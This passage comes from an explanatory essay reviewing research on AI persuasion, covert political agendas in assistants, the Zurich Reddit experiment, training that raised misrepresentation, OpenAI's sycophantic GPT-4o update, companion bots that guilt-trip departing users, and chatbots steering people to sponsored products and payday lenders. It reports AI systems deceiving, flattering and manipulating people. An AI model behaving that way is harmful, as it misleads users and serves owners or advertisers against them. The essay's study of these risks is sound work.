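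So AI can change what people do as well as how they answer surveys. The result's relevance to real fundraising is less clear, because the study supplied the money and nobody could give more than a pound. Another experiment with real donations had a different result. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but those who talked to it gave about as much as everyone else. This may be because Cheung's chatbot was there to advise, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed theirs to raise money, using a strategy that had worked in earlier research. If so, people's trust in a chatbot has little effect on their behaviour until someone uses that trust to pursue a goal.

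The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation in January would therefore do little for a campaign in November. It is still unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

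### Facts, accurate or not

Some of the same researchers had already traced AI's persuasiveness to the amount of information it supplies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. This is the British study that Simon described, although the paper reports more participants, 76,977 across three experiments.

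The researchers varied nearly everything people had suspected of making AI persuasive. Using personal information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for holding a view, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. This is surprising after years of worry about "microtargeting", or fitting political messages to individuals. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

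The model's instructions also mattered. It moved people by 10.6 points when researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen and draw out personal experiences as some canvassers do, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation again correlated closely with its effect. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

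Checkable claims give people reasons they can inspect, but the claims also have to be true if persuasion is to win out over manipulation. By the researchers' checks, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. In one experiment the same instruction cut GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%.

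The researchers also estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive option for everything at once. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The argument for capture has an unstated premise, that the winning uses of AI will differ from the ones people would choose. This trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is directly relevant to that premise. A campaign that tested several chatbots and kept the one that persuaded the most voters would tend to end up with a less accurate one, even if nobody there wanted to lie.

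However, the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce facts runs out of true ones and continues with false ones. If so, better-informed models could weaken the trade-off. The 2026 experiments give some support for this, since some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

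Listeners do little to enforce accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Someone who talks with such a bot can't distinguish the persuasion from the manipulation in the same message.

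Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether truth has an advantage, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated those that promoted conspiracies as more informative. But simply instructing the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections also undid the false beliefs.

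Being honest therefore makes a persuader only slightly less effective when the facts support its case, but much less effective when they don't. A shop that sells bad mattresses has much more to gain from dropping its bot's instruction to be truthful than a shop that sells good ones.

### Voters in three countries

In the other prominent study of 2025, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, 2,306 US citizens chatted before the 2024 presidential election with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

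Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effects were around ten points. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* study, told AFP that roughly one in ten participants in those two countries changed their voting intention (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The effects may have been smaller in the US because voters already knew more about Trump and Harris. Earlier research found that it is easier to change people's views of candidates they know less about.

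In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. They note that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. In all three countries, the bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to the facts.

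According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The result is more impressive in one way because the warning didn't protect them. But they had also agreed to sit through the attempt, whereas a voter in a real election can end the conversation.

### A hidden agenda in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk to an AI assistant about whatever they like. They built one much like commercial assistants, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

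For 1,422 people, the assistant now had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person whether or not they work. It could do this at most once per conversation, for a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. The other two groups kept an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks. Each person in one of these groups then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued at length against their view.

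The researchers chose a basic income as the topic to give the covert assistant a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it connects easily to everyday questions about money. An AI company might also plausibly want to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
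|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect of one percentage point is not distinguishable from zero, and the true effect could be nearly four points or none. The open conversation had about the effect expected from earlier experiments with participants from the same pool, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the difference between the covert and open effects.

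Much of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Other topics would have provided even fewer opportunities. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues cite similar figures for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In one week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for a recommendation on how to vote.

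But rarity is only part of the explanation, because even the people who received the covert arguments moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136). In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named the policy totaled just 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a passing remark would have little effect because it makes so few.

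The assistant could change attitudes more than it did in the main experiment. In an earlier test, the researchers gave it a similar hidden instruction to praise social media and paid people to discuss social media with it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. In the main experiment, choosing their own subjects seems to have protected participants more than any resistance to the arguments did.

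The comparison slightly favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about a basic income faded at the same rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month. That is still about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks, down from ten times.

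### What the owner of a chatbot could do

The low exposure could be increased. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, far fewer than Velez and colleagues had expected. They then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. Over the next three weeks, the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

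Everyone in the study saw the same suggestions, none of which mentioned a basic income. Velez and colleagues changed only the written instructions, and they acknowledge that a determined company might achieve more. The owner of a commercial assistant could go much further, because it also decides what the home page suggests, which sources the search function favours and how the model behaves after post-training.

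Exposure alone may not be enough, though. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they weren't measurably more persuaded. An owner who wants larger effects probably has to make the chatbot argue longer and harder, which users are more likely to notice. In one conspicuous case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

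Even in the restrained version, the covert group was 0.13 standard deviations more likely than people with the ordinary assistant to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 more likely to find it biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend. These differences are small, and the covert group neither trusted the assistant less nor used it measurably less. But the researchers were paying everyone for at least ten conversations a week, which gave annoyed participants a reason to stay that ordinary customers don't have.

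Suspicion also makes AI's arguments less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which argued against an economic misconception they held. When a short message first warned participants that the model was biased against their party, the correction was 28% less effective. Most of the effect survived, so neither an AI's owner nor the public can count on a campaign failing once people discover it.

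In the model of two rivals, these findings bear on *c*, the cost to the party that uses the influence. A large AI company has more to lose than a campaign consultant with no other product, because an assistant that pushes a political view puts the company's ordinary business at risk, and that business is worth far more than a basic income campaign.

### The Reddit test

One way around the shortage of openings is to go where people already ask for arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply leads them to reconsider, they award its author a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 and summarised the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

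For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. In one version, the models also received the poster's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. These personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time (13% to 25%), and replies without personal information won one 17% of the time (12% to 23%), so the guesses added almost nothing. A third version, which used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, won one 9% of the time. Human comments won one 3% of the time.

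The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The human rate includes anyone who left a quick comment, and the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about one in 13. Even so, when the researchers compared the AI with individual regular commenters, its replies without personal information did better than about 98% of those commenters.

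Some of those replies relied on invented identities, with accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study. Because the test mixed invented identities with real reasons, it can't show how much of the AI's success came from manipulation.

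According to the researchers, no user voiced a suspicion that a machine had written the comments. Users of the covert assistant, by contrast, know they are talking to a company's machine and may wonder why it keeps returning to the same policy. An AI using a false name on a forum looks like another stranger with an opinion, and it doesn't put its owner's other business at risk. This method is therefore more attractive to people with no reputation to protect, including those who run foreign influence campaigns. But its reach is also limited, because most people don't invite strangers to prove them wrong.

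### How good is AI at persuasion overall?

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, weighs the experiments against what AI seems to be doing in the world. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include deception, capturing attention, building relationships and even founding religions. On that definition, Linch estimates that AI was somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the autumn of 2026.

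Linch accepts that AI beats experts in short text conversations, and that researchers may not be getting the most out of the models. Linch's estimate is still lower because, if AI were as good as a professional at influencing people in general, Linch would expect to see more AI influence outside research, with larger effects.

A weakness of this reasoning is that visible effects may be rare because few people have tried, or because those who succeeded kept quiet. The estimate also combines skill with opportunity, so even a very persuasive AI could have little effect if it reached few people. Combining them is right for estimating the size of *g*, however, because competitors gain only from influence that reaches someone. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, which appeared seven weeks later, supports Linch's caution with better evidence than a general impression.

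That experiment does not show that the laboratory results were illusory. The same population moved by 21 percentage points when a chatbot argued openly, and the 2026 experiments found traces of such effects months later. Both sets of results can be explained if AI is very persuasive once someone is paying attention to it, but attention is scarce. Simon made this argument in September 2026, two months before Velez and colleagues published.

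### The size of the advantage

Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimated that a campaign spends $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those prices, a campaign using AI could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 voters for the money its rival spends to persuade one without it. That is a real advantage, but the rival could make up for it by raising more money or choosing a better candidate. It is also smaller than AI's threefold lead over canvassers in the donation experiment, because a campaign has to pay to reach voters however persuasive its chatbot is.

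Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to sit through an open conversation a month before a referendum. If the conversation raises support among them by 21 percentage points and 40% of that increase remains on voting day, support among all voters rises by less than a tenth of a point.

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. If a third of voters use the assistant and a covert instruction shifts their support by one point, support among all voters rises by a third of a point and the gap between the two sides changes by two-thirds of a point. That would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%. The true effect may be zero or several times larger than one point, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they say an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

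So it's true that small shifts decide close contests, but this doesn't show that every competitor has to use AI. Most contests aren't that close, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will be. As in the model, a party that cares only about finishing ahead will still want a small advantage if it has to give up little to get it. A party that doesn't use AI then faces persistent pressure to start, much like the pressure to buy a few more advertisements, but it can refuse and survive.

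Commerce may be different, because customers raise the subject themselves. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for them. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. A mattress shop's bot is in a similar position, since people come to it to talk about mattresses. The shop has no equivalent of the 40% of users who never encountered a basic income, so *g* could be considerably larger for a shop than for a campaign.

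Rivals can also copy the advantage quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a good laptop and added a second model that predicted which of its possible replies would be most persuasive. The small model then persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The advantage therefore depends on having a better system than rivals do, which leaves the companies that supply the best systems in a stronger position than the rivals who use them. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, if both sides of a contest depend on the same few models, the suppliers can affect the outcome by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

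All of these estimates are for chatbots that people barely knew. Participants in the 2026 experiments had no history with the chatbots, and people had used the covert assistant for four weeks when it began to argue. Barnes was worried about long-term companions. The covert experiment provides a hint of support for that worry, since the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but that difference could easily be chance. An experiment that followed people and their AI companions for a year or two would be much more informative.

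AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, may be able to influence users' choices without first getting their attention. An assistant designed to sell a particular hotel has to mention it and argue for it, but an agent with permission to book a room can choose the hotel itself. A user who is happy with the room may never ask what the alternatives were.

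## Does competing for customers and attention make AI deceptive?

A shop's chatbot has its customers' attention from the start. Whether it then deceives them depends a great deal on what the shop measures.

Suppose a mattress shop tries two versions of its bot on 1,000 customers each. The first answers questions and sells 50 mattresses. The second also tends to claim falsely that the discount ends tonight, and it sells 60. The owner looks only at sales, so he keeps the second version and trains the next one on its most successful conversations. Nobody asked for a false deadline, and the owner may never read a conversation that contains one. But suppose he waits a month and subtracts returns. If customers send back 2 of the first bot's mattresses and 15 of the second's, the honest bot comes out ahead, with 48 sales to 45, even though the shop has the same rivals.

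An owner can also tell a bot to lie. Accidental deception matters more for the claim that capture is inevitable, because it could happen even if the owner, the developer and the customers all want the bot to be honest.

### An experiment with simulated customers

The best-known test of the accidental route is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to win people over while staying faithful to the source.

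Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages, wrote thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message most characters preferred, along with the reasoning written before it, and trained the model that wrote the messages to produce more like it. In text feedback, they also trained that model to predict the thoughts each character had written about the two messages. They trained on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and tested on another 1,024.

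The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but not by much. The abstract's "6.3% increase in sales" means the audience chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained Llama's in 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. To see what else training had changed, El and Zou had GPT-4o check every message for several kinds of misbehaviour.

| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
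|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

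The study's most quoted figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of its posts still passed the disinformation check.

The abstract also pairs other headline figures that come from different training methods or different models. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised Llama's misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

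El and Zou report that misbehaviour increased in nine of ten cases, counting each combination of model and fault as one case, and their table supports this. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter under text feedback even though its posts became more popular. Some of the nine increases are tiny. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in 1,024 under text feedback. That is smaller than the variation between repeated checks, since GPT-4o's results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54% when it checked the untrained model's pitches three times.

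A bargain should also bring some benefit. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training, but they won at most 50.5% of comparisons, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no advantage.

Training models to win over an audience often increased misbehaviour, but the kind and amount also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by larger margins in sales and elections than they had with the first audience. But misbehaviour decreased in seven of the 20 combinations of model, training method and fault, compared with two before. Misrepresentation and populist language increased every time, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

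### What the simulation leaves out

The labels are broader than they sound. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source, even a correct one, and as populist if it used phrases such as "fight for the people". But some of the faults were real. One trained model invented a silicone case for a Garmin watch, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80.

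El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy, though nobody actually bought anything. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can make a model more appealing to real ones. It isn't evidence that deception sells, because at the rate GPT-4o found, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented the product, too few to explain the preference.

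The simulated customers, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, had no way to punish a lie. They couldn't open the parcel and find that the case wasn't silicone, send it back, or warn a friend. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. In the mattress example, their experiment corresponds to the owner who counts sales on the day and never looks at returns.

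It's also unclear whether the results would hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots, which developers have trained far more thoroughly to be honest. But a shop doesn't need a model that large, and each training run took El and Zou one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

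### The flattering update

In April 2025 a similar failure reached hundreds of millions of real users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier, simpler explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

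OpenAI had a chance to stop the release when some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of its pre-release tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

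In this case, the accidental route led to flattery outside a simulation, at a large company that didn't intend to flatter anyone. Competition didn't stop OpenAI from then withdrawing the version, which had done well in its user test, and saying it would add checks for sycophancy before future releases. The correction may have depended on how blatant the flattery was. A slightly less flattering model would probably have been rated just as highly, and there might have been no outcry to weigh against those ratings.

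### Companions that don't want you to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Their income depends on people coming back, so time spent in the app is an obvious metric. An assistant that finishes a task quickly scores badly on it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells from users to companion bots on six popular apps. The bots responded to roughly 40% of them with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, replies like these led to up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye than ordinary replies did. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the neediest replies also made them more inclined to give up the app.

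A company that measured minutes per session would therefore keep these replies, but it might drop them if it measured how many users remained after a year. An app that keeps its users for years because they have become dependent on it would do well on both measures. One of the six apps, Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a company can at least enter this market without them, though it is less clear whether it can win the market that way.

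### Advertising reaches the chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a second customer, the advertiser, whose interests may differ from the user's. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer published by the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers have the real money, so developers will stop improving the tool for its users and instead shape the users for advertisers.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. By late October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad sales reached a pace of $1 billion a year in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, many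 of whom see no ads, while a subscriber to the cheapest paid plan pays $8 a month. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that several agencies had just complained that the ads weren't performing.

These ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would never influence the answers and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations. The company also kept ads out of conversations about health and politics. The design fits the first promise, since one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and picks the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

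As long as ads stay separate from answers, a ChatGPT ad is closer to a poster beside a shop counter than to a dishonest salesperson. OpenAI still gains when people have more conversations and when more of those conversations are about things to buy, so advertising could affect how the model behaves even if advertisers have no control over its answers. But the stronger temptation is to let sponsors influence what the model says, and researchers have tested what would happen then.

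### Do people notice sponsored advice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books first. The others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied its instructions.

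Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The table's last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
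| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, but people were more than twice as likely to choose one when the chatbot was told to promote them. Adding labels and a warning only lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label on the book but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice.

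The chatbots could usually promote sponsored books without lying. Outright fabrications were only three percentage points more common in their descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. A fact-checker would miss this kind of manipulation because every sentence can be true. Checks like those in *Moloch's Bargain*, which look for false or unlawful claims, may therefore understate what a model learns when a company trains it to sell.

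The effect was probably large partly because little was at stake. In every group, more than 60% of participants chose to swap their book for a dollar, and people who care that little about a choice are easy to steer. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone spending $900 on a mattress would presumably resist more and read some reviews.

In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), many participants noticed the ads woven into a chatbot's answers, mainly because the bot didn't behave like the ChatGPT they knew. Some told it to stop. People will be less able to notice ads this way if the chatbots they know change too.

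### The same instruction, different models

Developers have a lot of influence over how much a model favours sponsors over customers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel site. The models' standing instructions gently encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines, and each model advised a customer choosing between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price. According to a summary by the marketing firm Goodie, 18 of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

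These companies all compete for many of the same customers. If competition determined how models treat their users, we'd expect the rates to be closer together. They may converge later, as rivals learn what is profitable.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models had the relevant facts, so a cautious customer can avoid this kind of steering with one request. But few people will think to make it if, like most of the book buyers, they don't notice anything wrong.

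The worst result concerned people in financial trouble. When instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials. The ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues think only the models' safety training can prevent this, not better-informed users or price-comparison sites. Both OpenAI models are old, but many of the open ones date from 2025 and 2026, and any lender can download them.

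### What honesty earns

A company can lose more from a lie than it gains. Suppose a misleading recommendation earns an assistant's owner $10, but any user who sees through it leaves, costing the owner $200 in future profit. The lie is then profitable only if fewer than one user in 20 sees through it. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 14.6% of participants still reported some bias. If the same share of users left, the owner would lose an average of about $29 per user to gain $10.

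The same figures apply differently to a shop whose customers buy one mattress every ten years, because it has almost no future profit to lose. Not everyone who notices leaves, either. In the paid experiment on a basic income, suspicion didn't measurably reduce use.

Revealing a promotion afterward also seems to hurt a chatbot more than a search page. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told people which books had been promoted and let them reconsider swapping theirs for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and hardly at all among those who had used the search page. Most people stood by their decision, so the effect was modest.

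Business customers are harder to fool. A firm that uses AI to write software or review contracts can test whether the results are right, compare suppliers and move a large contract elsewhere. It doesn't benefit from an assistant that praises bad code. Subscribers can leave too. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies will have to build trust to keep people paying. Both kinds of customer reward accuracy more reliably than an advertiser would, but subscribers can also enjoy flattery and may renew because of it.

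Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, the company promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside the conversation, because it wanted Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Anthropic is relying on subscriptions and business customers instead, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free* (Ticong, 2026).

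### Will the differences last?

OpenAI's history is a reason for doubt. Salvi and colleagues recall that companies now experimenting with ads in chatbots had earlier called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Ads have since arrived in ChatGPT, which, according to Fortune (2026), many in the industry had long considered inevitable given the cost of running the most advanced models.

Competition also gave AI companies reasons to hold off on ads. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, this stopped work on advertising entirely. For a few weeks, OpenAI put keeping users ahead of making money from ads. Google could afford to wait because its search engine was profitable. Two days before OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans in January, Google said it had no current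 plans for ads in its Gemini app, though it was already showing them in the AI summaries on its search page.

The promise to keep ads out of the answers has a shorter record. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compares the launch to the early days of advertising at Google and Facebook, which also began with harmless-looking links, and notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. OpenAI has since made some of these changes. By August, most campaigns were priced by the click or aimed at a result such as a purchase, and OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In October it added a format with pictures (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

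None of this breaks the promise, and OpenAI reports that its measures of users' trust have held up. But the pressure to break it will probably grow, because advertisers are increasingly paying for results, and the book experiment suggests that a chatbot gets far better results by arguing for a product than by just displaying it. The thing to watch is how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. If ad income ever becomes part of the model's training score, the model will start to learn what sells, regardless of how the ads below its answers are labeled.

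Anthropic's pledge has cost it less than the same pledge would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic never depended on a huge number of nonpaying users. The pledge is Anthropic's own announcement about its own product, and the company could change it. We'll know more about how firm the pledge is if subscriptions and business sales ever fall short.

A single company could also offer an honest assistant to some customers and a sponsored one to others. People can already avoid ChatGPT's ads by paying for a better plan or accepting fewer free messages. An audit with 91 simulated accounts, reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. This isn't necessarily a bad deal for them. In the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some users who see ads are better off than they would be if the company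 offered only subscriptions, because ads can fund a more capable free assistant, but the other users are worse off. If sponsors ever influenced the answers, however, the poorest users would get less reliable advice than everyone else.

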